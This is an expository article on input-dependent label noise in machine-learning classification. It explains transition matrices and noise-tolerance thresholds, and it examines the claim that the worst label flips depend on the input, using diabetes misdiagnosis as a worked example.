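# Label Noise That Depends on the Input: Worst-Case Label Flips and Why Feature-Independent Tests Are Optimistic

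## What label noise is and how it can depend on the input

In supervised classification, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it or an email with the verdict "spam". Label noise, the presence of wrong labels among those examples, is common. In their survey *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, Frénay and Verleysen (2014) trace it to experts who lack information, make mistakes or disagree with each other, and to data-entry errors. They cite estimates that data-entry errors affect around five percent of the entries in real-world databases when nobody takes specific measures against them.

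Researchers usually test how much label noise a learning method can tolerate by taking a clean dataset, changing some of its labels at random and training on the result. These changes usually don't depend on the input, so a blurred picture of a cat is as likely to be relabeled "dog" as a sharp one. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, argued that the most damaging changes do depend on the input, and that these tests therefore give optimistic estimates of worst-case robustness. Judging that argument requires defining what makes a label wrong and which label changes are allowed.

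### A diagnosis as a label

Oyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that learns to detect cancer from biomarkers and from diagnoses that are sometimes mistaken. Mistaken diagnoses are also well documented in diabetes. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. In type 2, the body still makes insulin, and treatments other than insulin can work. A small group of patients has monogenic diabetes, caused by a fault in a single gene. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to distinguish the three types using measurements a doctor can take at diagnosis, such as age, body mass index (BMI) and blood glucose. These measurements are the features, or input, $x$. The true label $Y^*$ is the type of diabetes the patient has, and the observed label $Y$ is the type entered in the record. The training data contain pairs of $x$ and $Y$ but not $Y^*$.

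Features rarely determine the class with certainty. The clean posterior, $m^*_k(x) = P(Y^* = k \mid X = x)$, is the probability that a patient with measurements $x$ truly has type $k$. Thomas and Jones (2023), in *The challenges of identifying and studying type 1 diabetes in adults*, show how much this probability can vary with age at diagnosis, even for patients with similar BMIs. Among people diagnosed with diabetes before the age of 20, 96 percent of whom have type 1, a BMI under 25 raises the probability of type 1 to 99 percent. Among people diagnosed at 50 or later, 1 percent of whom have type 1, the same BMI raises it to only 5 percent.

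The Bayes classifier picks the class with the highest clean posterior at each input. No classifier that uses only $x$ can be right more often, but the Bayes classifier still errs whenever a patient has one of the less likely types. The runner-up class at an input is the one with the second-highest clean posterior.

Training on hospital records instead estimates the noisy posterior, $m_k(x) = P(Y = k \mid X = x)$, the probability that somebody recorded type $k$ for a patient with measurements $x$. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training approaches the noisy Bayes classifier, which picks the class with the highest noisy posterior. In this idealised setting, label noise does harm only at inputs where the two Bayes classifiers disagree.

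The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of all training labels that are wrong, and the local flip rate is the share that are wrong among examples with a given input. Clean accuracy is the share of a classifier's predictions that match the true labels, while noisy accuracy is the share that match the observed labels, which may be wrong.

### From true labels to observed ones

One set of numbers describes how labels go wrong. The transition probability

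$$\eta_{ki}(x) = P(Y = i \mid Y^* = k, X = x)$$

is the chance that an example with input $x$ and true class $k$ receives the label $i$. At a fixed input these numbers form a square table, the transition matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each observed label. Every row sums to 1, and the diagonal entry $\eta_{kk}(x)$ is the chance of a correct label. (Conventions differ. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts the true class in the columns, so anyone comparing formulas has to check which index comes first.)

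With $c$ classes, an example can end up with label $k$ in $c$ ways, one for each class it might truly belong to. Its true class is $i$ with probability $m^*_i(x)$, and the labeller then writes $k$ with probability $\eta_{ik}(x)$. Adding up the routes gives the identity on which Oyen and colleagues build their theory:

$$m_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{c} \eta_{ik}(x)\, m^*_i(x).$$

Take a lean patient of 45 and suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean posterior and the doctors' habits for such patients look like this:

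| True type | Clean posterior | Recorded as type 1 | Recorded as type 2 | Recorded as monogenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Type 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Monogenic | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The noisy posterior for type 1 is 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.42. For type 2 it is 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.57, which leaves 0.01 for monogenic diabetes. So the Bayes classifier predicts type 1, but the noisy Bayes classifier predicts type 2. The prediction changes even though the local flip rate is only 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.225, which means more than three in four labels at this input are correct.

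For patients like this one, changing the prediction from "type 1" to "type 2" lowers clean accuracy from 55 to 40 percent but raises noisy accuracy from 42 to 57 percent. If the hospital tests its classifier on further records from the same doctors, it measures noisy accuracy, so a classifier that has learned the doctors' mistakes scores higher.

### Wrong labels, uncertain cases and corrupted inputs

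Four in ten of the patients in this example have type 2, so the label "type 2" is correct for them. Their measurements resemble those of people with type 1, which makes them hard to classify, but this difficulty is not label noise.

Observed labels alone cannot separate label noise from class overlap. A hospital that finds 42 percent of such patients recorded as type 1 and 57 percent as type 2 might have careless doctors, or faultless doctors and a population in which those are the true proportions. Oyen and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not distinguishable in general. Frénay and Kabán (2014) make the same point about fitting models in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, citing a probabilistic model of label noise for which infinitely many solutions explain the data equally well, so that only prior information can decide between them.

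In diabetes, information of that kind arrives years later. The body releases C-peptide along with insulin, so its level shows how much insulin a patient still makes. Thomas and Jones note that levels in type 1 and type 2 overlap at diagnosis and that the test is most useful in long-standing disease. Studies that tested people with a long-standing clinical diagnosis of type 1 found that about one in six had C-peptide in the type 2 range. For those patients, it seems fair to call the label wrong and not just the diagnosis difficult.

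Many labelling tasks have no such later test, and for some it is doubtful that a true label exists. Frénay and Verleysen mention electrocardiograms, where experts seldom agree on exactly where one signal pattern ends and the next begins. One response is to replace each input's single label with a distribution over classes, built from the votes of several annotators. The transition probabilities above assume that every example has one true class, which is a simplification for tasks like these.

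Errors can also occur in the input. A clerk who types 54 for 45 corrupts a feature but leaves the diagnosis intact. Frénay and Verleysen call this feature noise and distinguish it from label noise, but in practice the two are hard to separate because a bad input often causes a bad label. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, used this mechanism to build test datasets. They degraded clean images, for instance by lowering the contrast or adding stray pixels, and had a pool of classifiers label the results. Stray pixels that close the gaps in a handwritten 5 can turn it into a plausible 8. The datasets keep both versions of every image. If a learner receives the original image with the label "8", only the label is wrong, but if it receives the degraded image, the input is corrupted too and "8" may even be the most reasonable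 answer.

### Uniform, class-dependent and feature-dependent noise

The usual types of label noise differ in how much the transition probabilities may vary.

Uniform noise is the most restrictive model. Every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely to replace it, so $\eta_{kk} = 1 - \varepsilon$ and $\eta_{ki} = \varepsilon/(c-1)$ for each wrong class $i$. Frénay and Verleysen compare it to tossing a biased coin to decide whether the label is wrong, then rolling a fair die with $c - 1$ faces to choose the wrong label. If the noise had been uniform for the 45-year-old patient, with the same local flip rate of 22.5 percent, type 1 would have remained the most likely class, with a noisy posterior of 0.48, compared with 0.38 for type 2 and 0.15 for monogenic diabetes.

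People sometimes produce this kind of noise on purpose. *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* (2026) traces the method to a 1965 survey technique for questions that respondents would rather avoid. A random device keeps the true answer with a fixed probability and otherwise reports one of the other answers, all equally likely, so that no single report reveals the respondent's true answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses it to protect records, with a keep probability of $e^a/(e^a + c - 1)$ for $c$ classes, where a smaller $a$ means more privacy. With three classes and $a = 2$, about 79 percent of true values survive. *BlockRR* (2026) covers versions that randomize training labels specifically. The noise can also arise without the data collector intending it. *Countering Noisy Labels By Learning From Auxiliary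 Clean Labels* (2019) points to spammers on crowdsourcing platforms, who are paid for labels they choose at random.

Under class-dependent noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the input only through its true class, so a single transition matrix describes the noise in the whole dataset. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of a medical study that compares patients with healthy controls. The patients may get a biopsy, which would be too invasive for the controls, so the controls get a cheaper and less accurate test. Controls are therefore mislabeled more often than patients. This noise is class-dependent if the cheaper test is equally unreliable for every control, which is a strong condition.

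Oyen and colleagues describe matrices of this kind by their spread, the number of wrong classes a true class can flip to. At a spread of 1, all the errors in a class go to a single wrong class. The spread determines how much class-dependent noise a classifier can tolerate before its accuracy on cleanly labeled data collapses.

Feature-independent noise is either uniform or class-dependent. In both cases, once the true class is known, the probability of a flip does not depend on the input. Much of the field still assumes this kind of noise. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* calls class-dependent noise standard in the literature, and adds that methods that assume it have worked in practice even where the noise may vary from one example to the next.

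Under feature-dependent noise, which many papers call instance-dependent noise, $\eta_{ki}(x)$ may change with $x$ in any way. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) associates this noise with tasks where the reliability of a label depends on the quality or difficulty of the individual case, and gives medical image diagnosis as the canonical example.

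Adult diabetes fits the description closely. More than 95 percent of new cases in adults are type 2, so doctors expect type 2. According to *Reclassification of type 2 diabetes to type 1 diabetes in Asturias (Spain)*, around 40 percent of patients whose type 1 diabetes begins after the age of 30 are first diagnosed with type 2, and the rate of misdiagnosis climbs with age at onset. Thomas and Jones report evidence that this is not just because the disease looks different in older people. The study they describe defined type 1 by the presence of at least two of the relevant antibodies, regardless of the doctor's diagnosis. Symptoms and blood glucose were similar in patients diagnosed before and after 35, yet doctors were far less likely to diagnose type 1 in the older group. Age by itself therefore shifted the label among patients with the same true class and roughly the same clinical picture.

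The mistakes can persist. About a third of people with type 1 diabetes, as defined by severe insulin deficiency, start treatment without insulin, and 47 percent of that third still report having type 2 after 17 years with the disease. Type 2 can also be mislabeled as type 1. *Type 1 diabetes defined by severe insulin deficiency occurs after 30 years* found that a quarter of people who met its criteria for type 2 but had started insulin at diagnosis reported a diagnosis of type 1.

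When noise depends on features, a single flip rate describes it poorly. Frénay and Verleysen observe that the average can be close to zero even when errors are concentrated in one region of the input space. Under class-dependent noise, the average can also be low when many examples of a rare class are mislabeled. In the table above, doctors mislabel 80 percent of the monogenic patients, which adds 4 percentage points to the local flip rate. Recent work therefore tends to specify the noise example by example. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), for instance, gives each image its own flip rate and fixes only the mean. Theorists often limit the local rate too, as in bounded noise, where it must stay below a fixed limit that is less than one half.

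### Where the errors fall and which class they name

Any transition matrix answers two questions at each input: how likely the label is to be wrong, and which wrong class replaces the true one. For $i \neq k$ the entry factors accordingly,

$$\eta_{ki}(x) = \bigl(1 - \eta_{kk}(x)\bigr) \cdot P(Y = i \mid Y \neq k,\, Y^* = k,\, X = x),$$

and either factor can depend on the input without the other. Sáez (2022), in *Noise Models in Classification*, who reviewed 72 published recipes for adding noise to data, names the two steps selection and disruption. One recipe in the review selects examples whose value on some feature falls within a chosen interval, then gives them a wrong label at random. Another selects examples at random and gives each the class of its nearest neighbour from a different class. With only two classes the second freedom vanishes, since there is only one wrong label to give.

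In diabetes diagnosis, both the chance of an error and the choice of wrong label appear to depend on the patient. Doctors are more likely to misdiagnose type 1 diabetes when it begins later in life, and they usually mistake it for type 2, the most plausible alternative in an older adult.

The distinction matters most when an adversary wants to do damage. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses it to separate noise from poisoning attacks. A poisoner chooses which examples to alter, within a budget, whereas under noise a random process determines which examples can be altered. This holds even in models of malicious noise, where an adversary then decides what to do with those examples.

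### NCAR, NAR and NNAR

Applied papers often use different names, which Frénay and Verleysen adapted from the statistics of missing data. Labels are noisy completely at random (NCAR) if errors are independent of both the features and the true class. They are noisy at random (NAR) if errors depend only on the true class, and noisy not at random (NNAR) if errors depend on the features as well. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) classifies crowdworkers' random slips as NCAR and their errors on examples that people find hard as NNAR.

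NCAR is roughly uniform noise, NAR is class-dependent noise and NNAR is feature-dependent noise. The match is not exact because the definitions cover whether an error occurs but not which wrong label results. For example, Oyen and colleagues test a type of noise that flips every label with the same probability but chooses the replacement according to what is plausible at that input. This noise is NCAR if the definition is taken literally, even though it is feature-dependent because its transition probabilities vary with the input. Sáez addresses this by classifying selection and disruption separately.

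Authors also define these terms differently. Diochnos classifies random noise that depends on the features as NAR and reserves NNAR for adversaries, noting that the three terms are not a universally accepted partition. The scope of a theorem about "NAR noise" can therefore depend on which definition its author used. Frénay and Verleysen also equate NNAR with what medical researchers call differential misclassification, but the two only roughly match. In *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, errors in recording an outcome count as nondifferential if their rates are the same for exposed and unexposed people with the same characteristics. Those rates may still vary with the characteristics, which a machine-learning researcher would call dependence on features.

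Even the simplest kind of label noise is defined inconsistently. Sáez found that authors use "symmetric" and "uniform" both for noise that always substitutes a wrong class and for noise that redraws the label from all $c$ classes, including the correct one. Under the second definition, some redrawn labels are still correct, so with three classes a nominal noise level of 60 percent produces a flip rate of only 40 percent.

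## Why evenly spread noise does little harm up to a threshold

The easiest way to see why uniform noise does so little harm is to treat it as redrawing each label, with probability $p$, from all $c$ classes, including the correct one. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the flip rate for this version as $\varepsilon = p(c-1)/c$. At every input, the noisy posterior of each class is its clean posterior multiplied by $1-p$, plus $p/c$. Because $p/c$ is the same for every class, the noise shrinks the differences between the classes' posteriors without favouring any wrong class.

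The identity for the noisy posterior gives the same result in terms of the flip rate. Class $k$ keeps a share $1-\varepsilon$ of its own labels and gains a share $\varepsilon/(c-1)$ of the labels of every other class. The clean posteriors of those other classes add up to $1 - m^*_k(x)$, so

$$m_k(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,m^*_k(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}\bigl(1-m^*_k(x)\bigr) = m^*_k(x)\left(1-\frac{c\varepsilon}{c-1}\right) + \frac{\varepsilon}{c-1},$$

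which is the form Oyen and colleagues use. The last term is the same for every class and cancels when we compare two of them:

$$m_k(x) - m_j(x) = \left(1-\frac{c\varepsilon}{c-1}\right)\bigl(m^*_k(x) - m^*_j(x)\bigr).$$

While the first bracket is positive, the most probable class under the true labels is also the most probable under the noisy ones, though by a smaller margin. The bracket reaches zero at the threshold for uniform noise, $\varepsilon = (c-1)/c$, which is 50 percent for two classes, 90 percent for ten and 99.9 percent for a thousand. At that flip rate $p = 1$, so every label is drawn uniformly at random and the labels contain no information about the true classes.

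An ambiguous input in a ten-class problem might have a clean posterior of 0.60 for the leading class, 0.30 for the runner-up and 0.0125 for each of the other eight.

| Flip rate | Leading class | Runner-up class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.489 | 0.256 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.189 | 0.061 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With half of all labels wrong, the lead falls from 30 points to 13, but the noisy Bayes classifier still makes the same decision as the clean one. Past the threshold, the order reverses. At a flip rate of 0.95, the three values are 0.072, 0.089 and 0.105, so the noisy Bayes classifier picks one of the classes that were least likely to be right.

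### When the wrong labels go to only a few classes

Uniform noise does little harm because it spreads the flipped labels evenly across the wrong classes. For an input that clearly belongs to one of ten classes, a flip rate of 50 percent leaves the correct label with a probability of 50 percent and each wrong label with under 6 percent. Class-dependent noise can concentrate the flipped labels on a single wrong class.

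Suppose each class's errors go in equal shares to $s$ wrong classes, where $s$ is the spread. At a clear-cut input the correct label then has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and each of the $s$ rivals has $\varepsilon/s$. The correct label leads as long as

$$1-\varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon}{s}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

In a ten-class problem, a spread of 9 is the uniform case, with a tipping point of 90 percent. The tipping point falls to 83 percent at a spread of 5 and 67 percent at a spread of 2. At a spread of 1, the single wrong class outnumbers the true class once more than half the labels are wrong, so the tipping point is 50 percent regardless of the number of classes. Dividing the errors unequally also lowers the tipping point. If the most common wrong class receives a share $t$ of the errors, the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1/(1+t)$. With five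 possible wrong classes, one of which receives 60 percent of the errors, the tipping point is therefore 62.5 percent, compared with 83 percent for an even split.

Oyen and colleagues derive $s/(s+1)$ slightly differently, by writing the noisy posterior as the uniform formula with $s+1$ in place of $c$. That expression is exact only if every other class can flip into class $k$, which requires $s = c-1$, though it is a good approximation where classes barely overlap. So $s/(s+1)$ is the flip rate at which class-dependent noise ruins decisions on easy inputs, but where classes overlap, decisions can change at much lower rates. Suppose class A flips only to B, B only to C and C only to A, and an input has a clean posterior of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. B gains all of A's wrong labels, while A gains none because C has zero probability at this input. B takes the lead at a flip rate of about 15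 percent. If A and B flipped to each other instead, A would keep its lead, however small, up to a flip rate of 50 percent.

How much this costs depends on how many close calls there are. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, cite a 1992 result by Gábor Lugosi for two classes with flip rates $a$ and $b$, both below one half. With unlimited data, training on the noisy labels can multiply the Bayes classifier's error by up to

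$$1 + \frac{2|a-b|}{1-2\max(a,b)}.$$

Flip rates of 10 and 30 percent can therefore double the error. This matters if the best possible classifier errs on a tenth of cases, but not if the classes are perfectly separable, because the error being doubled is then zero.

Spread affects accuracy in practice. In the text-classification experiments of *AlleNoise* (2024), ordinary training reached 74.8 percent accuracy with clean labels, 68.9 percent with 40 percent uniform noise, and 55.1 percent with the same amount of noise at a spread of 1. Both noise settings are below their tipping points, so a real learner can lose considerable accuracy before the threshold.

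### Two accuracy curves and two kinds of learner

Part of the explanation is that a trained network need not behave like a Bayes classifier. With ten classes that don't overlap, a learner that picks the most probable noisy label at each input has a clean accuracy of 100 percent at every flip rate $\varepsilon$ below 90 percent, after which its clean accuracy collapses. Its noisy accuracy falls linearly as $1-\varepsilon$, because that share of the test labels is correct.

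Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, described a different learner. They argued that a network with enough capacity to memorise its training labels also reproduces the noise on new inputs, predicting each wrong class as often as the training labels contained it. Such a prediction can match a noisy test label in two ways. Both can be correct, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or both can be wrong and name the same wrong class, which for uniform noise has probability $\varepsilon^2/(c-1)$. Noisy accuracy is then quadratic in the flip rate:

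$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{c-1}.$$

At a spread of 1, the second term becomes $\varepsilon^2$. This learner's clean accuracy is $1-\varepsilon$, so it has no flat stretch.

| Flip rate, ten classes | Picks the top class: clean / noisy accuracy | Reproduces the noise: clean / noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% / 80% | 80% / 64% |
| 0.5 | 100% / 50% | 50% / 28% |
| 0.9 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |

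The quadratic reaches its minimum of $1/c$ at the uniform tipping point, then rises because the learner and the test labels increasingly share the same mistakes. It rises only to 11 percent with ten classes, but to 100 percent with two. If every label is flipped in the two-class case, a classifier that has learned the flipped labels agrees with all of them.

Oyen and colleagues extend the quadratic to overlapping classes. Writing $\bar m^*$ for the average clean posterior of the true class, they give the noisy accuracy of the Bayes classifier as

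$$\bar m^*\left(1-\frac{c\varepsilon}{c-1}\right)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}\left(2-\frac{c\varepsilon}{c-1}\right).$$

With $\bar m^* = 1$ this is the formula of Chen and colleagues. But its attribution to the Bayes classifier is doubtful, because the learner in the proof by Oyen and colleagues predicts class $i$ with probability $m_i(x)$ and so reproduces the noise. A learner that always picks the top class has linear noisy accuracy. Their formula for clean accuracy is for this top-class learner, and it gives a plateau followed by a steep drop. The two curves they plot side by side therefore belong to different learners, although both have the same tipping point.

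A smaller problem is Oyen and colleagues' conclusion that clean accuracy at the threshold is half its original value. It comes from a smooth approximation to "pick the largest" in which one term stands in for all $c-1$ rival classes. With an exact tie between ten classes, accuracy is at chance, which is 10 percent.

Real networks fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues added label noise to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, then trained a 110-layer network on half of it and tested the network on the other half. They deliberately chose a large network as a worst case. Noisy accuracy followed the quadratic, and at 70 percent uniform noise the network's confusions closely matched the transition matrix. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reported the same behaviour in a network trained to separate animals from objects after 30 percent of the cats were labelled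 "object". The network misclassified roughly 30 percent of new cats, while the Bayes classifier would call every cat an animal.

In other CIFAR-10 results, accuracy stays closer to flat as noise rises. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 87, 82, 74 and 54 percent at uniform noise rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. A learner that reproduced the noise would have reached at most 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. A method that discourages memorisation gave 92, 91, 89 and 81 percent.

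Memorising wrong labels is not always harmful. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to separate 5,600 cats and dogs while also fitting 1,400 car images with random labels. Small or shallow models got worse at cats and dogs as they fitted the cars. Large, deep networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and the pattern held when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars. This test is milder than 70 percent noise over ten classes, so it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, but it is evidence against treating memorisation as harmful in itself.

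### The experiments on Gaussian classes

Oyen and colleagues checked both tipping points on artificial data, where the true posteriors are known. They drew points in two dimensions from up to ten Gaussian clusters, one per class, some overlapping and others well separated. Each class had 100 training points and 100 test points. The classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained the network five times at each setting, from different random starting weights.

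Under uniform noise, clean accuracy held up until the flip rate reached a threshold, then dropped steeply. The threshold was higher with more classes. Accuracy on the noisy test labels was very low before the drop, which Oyen and colleagues take as a sign that the network was not fitting the noise. With ten classes, the network could hardly have fit the noise, because it had only about 250 adjustable weights for 1,000 training labels. At a flip rate of 0.8, the 100 points in each class have on average 20 correct labels and about 9 of each wrong one, which is apparently enough for a network this size to learn the class.

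The experiments with class-dependent noise used spreads of 1, 2 and 5. The position of the drop depended on the spread and not on the number of classes, and at a spread of 1 the drop came at 0.5. The same dependence on spread appeared in five dimensions with up to 50 classes.

These results support the theory under favourable conditions, with simple clusters and a network too small to memorise. The steps of 0.1 are too coarse to distinguish a drop at 0.67 from one at 0.63. Every trial used the same points, so the variation over five seeds reflects differences in training but not in the sampled data.

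### Earlier findings of robustness to massive noise

The idea that deep learning tolerates random labels predates this theory. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more copies with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network reached 91 percent accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. Because some random labels are right by chance, about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, which put the flip rate at 89 percent, just below the threshold. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, reached only about 40 percent accuracy on the same data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was around 85 percent with ten random labels per clean one (a flip rate of about 82 percent).

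They also made some wrong digits more common than others among the random labels. With 20 random labels per clean one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one, as the plurality argument predicts.

Priebe and colleagues later proved that under uniform noise below $(c-1)/c$, a network's error converges to that of the Bayes classifier with no correction for the noise, provided its estimated probabilities converge to the noisy posterior as data accumulate. They cite earlier theorems that the probabilities do converge for certain networks, including some with more weights than training examples. Their convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 degraded very slowly up to the 90 percent limit, although the researchers had done nothing to guarantee convergence.

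More recent figures are similar. *LiLAW* (2025) tests a method for reweighting training examples. On a version of the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, it reports 80.9 percent accuracy without added noise, 75.2 percent with 50 percent uniform noise and 53.0 percent with 90 percent. Without the method, accuracy at 90 percent noise is less than three points lower, so most of the robustness does not come from the method.

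### What the result requires

Both tipping points assume ample data. The noise shrinks the gaps between classes, and a small gap takes more examples to detect. Diochnos works this out for two classes with uniform noise and a finite set of $H$ candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the noisy labels, achieves a clean error below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples is at least

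$$\frac{2}{\alpha^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\ln\frac{2H}{\delta}.$$

This is 2.8 times as many examples as clean labels require at a flip rate of 20 percent, 25 times as many at 40 percent and 100 times as many at 45 percent. For $c$ classes, the same argument works with $1 - c\varepsilon/(c-1)$ in place of $1-2\varepsilon$, so ten classes at 80 percent noise require 81 times as many.

The MNIST results of Rolnick and colleagues fit this scaling well. To reach 90 percent accuracy, they needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The surviving share of the signal, $1-p$, falls from 1/11 to 1/51. If the total data must grow with the inverse square of that share, the number of clean labels must grow with its inverse, which is a factor of 51/11, or about 4.6, compared with the observed factor of 5.

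The learner must also be able to represent the Bayes classifier, at least if it works by estimating posteriors. Empirical risk minimisation can do without this. Under uniform noise, a classifier with clean error $R$ has noisy error

$$R\left(1-\frac{c\varepsilon}{c-1}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

so below the tipping point, the better of any two classifiers on clean labels is also the better on noisy ones, however poor both may be. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property immunity. But counting errors is computationally awkward, and most training minimises a smoother substitute. With a restricted set of classifiers and a convex substitute, even random flips can do serious harm.

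The remaining condition is that flips fall evenly over the inputs. The derivations used one value of $\varepsilon$ everywhere, but classes are compared separately at each input, so the result there depends on the local flip rate. With ten classes and uniform noise at 20 percent, every local rate is 20 percent, far below the threshold. Concentrating the same number of flips on a fifth of the inputs would make every label there wrong.

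## The argument that the worst flips depend on the input

Oyen and colleagues claim that the worst label noise depends on the input, based on the idea of concentrating the flips on a few inputs. Their half-page derivation leaves some of the claim's conditions unstated. The full argument has four premises.

1. The learner predicts the class with the highest noisy posterior at each input.
2. Noise therefore does harm at an input only if it lifts some other class above the one that leads under the true labels.
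3. The number of flips this takes depends on the leading class's margin over the runner-up, which varies with the input, as does the identity of the runner-up.
4. The flips may fall on any inputs in any proportion, as long as their average rate is $\varepsilon$.

If all four hold, the most harmful way to use a fixed number of flips is to put them only where they change predictions. Uniform noise spreads them across all inputs, and below its tipping point it changes no predictions.

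Oyen and colleagues consider a single input $x$ where the noise relabels a share $p$ of the examples of true class $k$ as class $j$. The noisy posterior of $k$ falls to $(1-p)\,m^*_k(x)$ whichever class $j$ is, while that of $j$ rises to $m^*_j(x) + p\,m^*_k(x)$. The runner-up overtakes $k$ at the smallest $p$ because it was already closest. Since the runner-up differs from input to input, they conclude that worst-case noise is a function of $x$ and that any evaluation without such a dependence is optimistic. So far they have shown only that the choice of wrong class should depend on the input. They later consider where the flips should fall, which proves to be the more important choice.

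### What it costs to change one prediction

Let $k$ be the leading class at $x$ under the true labels and $j$ the runner-up, and let the noise move a share $q$ of all the labels at $x$ from $k$ to $j$. The leader drops to $m^*_k - q$ and the runner-up rises to $m^*_j + q$, so the runner-up takes the lead once

$$q > \frac{m^*_k(x) - m^*_j(x)}{2}.$$

The 2 appears because each flip counts twice, once against the leader and once for its rival.

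A classifier's clean accuracy at $x$ is the clean posterior of the class it predicts. Switching its prediction from $k$ to $j$ therefore lowers accuracy by $m^*_k(x) - m^*_j(x)$, which is twice the share of labels that the noise had to flip. This ratio is the same at every input. When $k$ has a narrow lead, a few flips change the prediction, but the new prediction is nearly as accurate as the old one. The share of flips needed and the accuracy lost both grow in proportion to the lead.

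Flips that fall short of the threshold achieve nothing against this learner, and flips beyond it add nothing.

### Why the loss is never more than twice the flip rate

No other arrangement of flips beats that exchange rate. To prove it, let $\varepsilon(x)$ be the local flip rate, $k$ the leading class under the true labels and $i$ the class that the noisy Bayes classifier picks. The extra error at $x$ is $m^*_k - m^*_i$. Because $i$ won under the noisy labels, $m_i - m_k$ is zero or positive, and adding it gives

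$$m^*_k - m^*_i \;\le\; (m^*_k - m_k) + (m_i - m^*_i).$$

The first bracket is the net share of labels that class $k$ loses to the noise. It can't exceed the share of labels at $x$ that are wrong, which is $\varepsilon(x)$. The second bracket is the net share that class $i$ gains, and the same limit applies. The extra error at $x$ is therefore at most $2\varepsilon(x)$, and averaging over all inputs gives

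$$\text{excess risk of the noisy Bayes classifier} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon.$$

This holds for any number of classes and any label noise. The proof also shows that noise reaches the bound only if every wrong label belongs to an example of the leading class and names the class that overtakes it, and the two classes end up almost tied, with the wrong one barely ahead. Any other flip raises $\varepsilon$ without adding to the loss.

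With two classes, the bound also follows from an inequality that *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers* (2020) calls well known. If a classifier estimates the posterior and predicts the class whose estimated probability exceeds one half, its excess risk is at most twice the average error of the estimate. The noisy posterior is such an estimate, and at each input it is off by at most the local flip rate. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) bounds the excess risk of any classifier, including one trained on finite data. Where noise changes the Bayes classifier, that bound has an extra term equal to the excess risk of the noisy Bayes classifier. So $2\varepsilon$ limits only the excess risk that more data cannot remove, and a classifier trained on limited data can have a larger excess risk.

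Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, obtained a similar bound for empirical risk minimisation with two classes. The excess misclassification risk is at most $3\rho$ plus a term that vanishes as the amount of data grows, where $\rho$ is an upper bound, at every input, on the sum of the two classes' flip probabilities. This is looser than $2\varepsilon$ because $\rho$ must cover the worst input while $\varepsilon$ is an average, but it allows for a learner restricted to a limited set of classifiers.

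They also proved that no method using noisy labels alone can guarantee an excess risk below $\rho/16$. Their proof uses the fewest flips that can erase a class's lead. At one ambiguous input, one class leads with a posterior of $1/(2-\rho)$, and the noise flips a share $\rho/2$ of that class's labels. With $\rho = 0.2$, the class leads by 0.556 to 0.444. Flipping a tenth of its labels changes 5.6 percent of all labels at that input, which is half the lead, and so produces a tie. If the other class leads by the same amount and has the same share of its labels flipped, the noisy data are identical, so a learner can only guess which class really leads.

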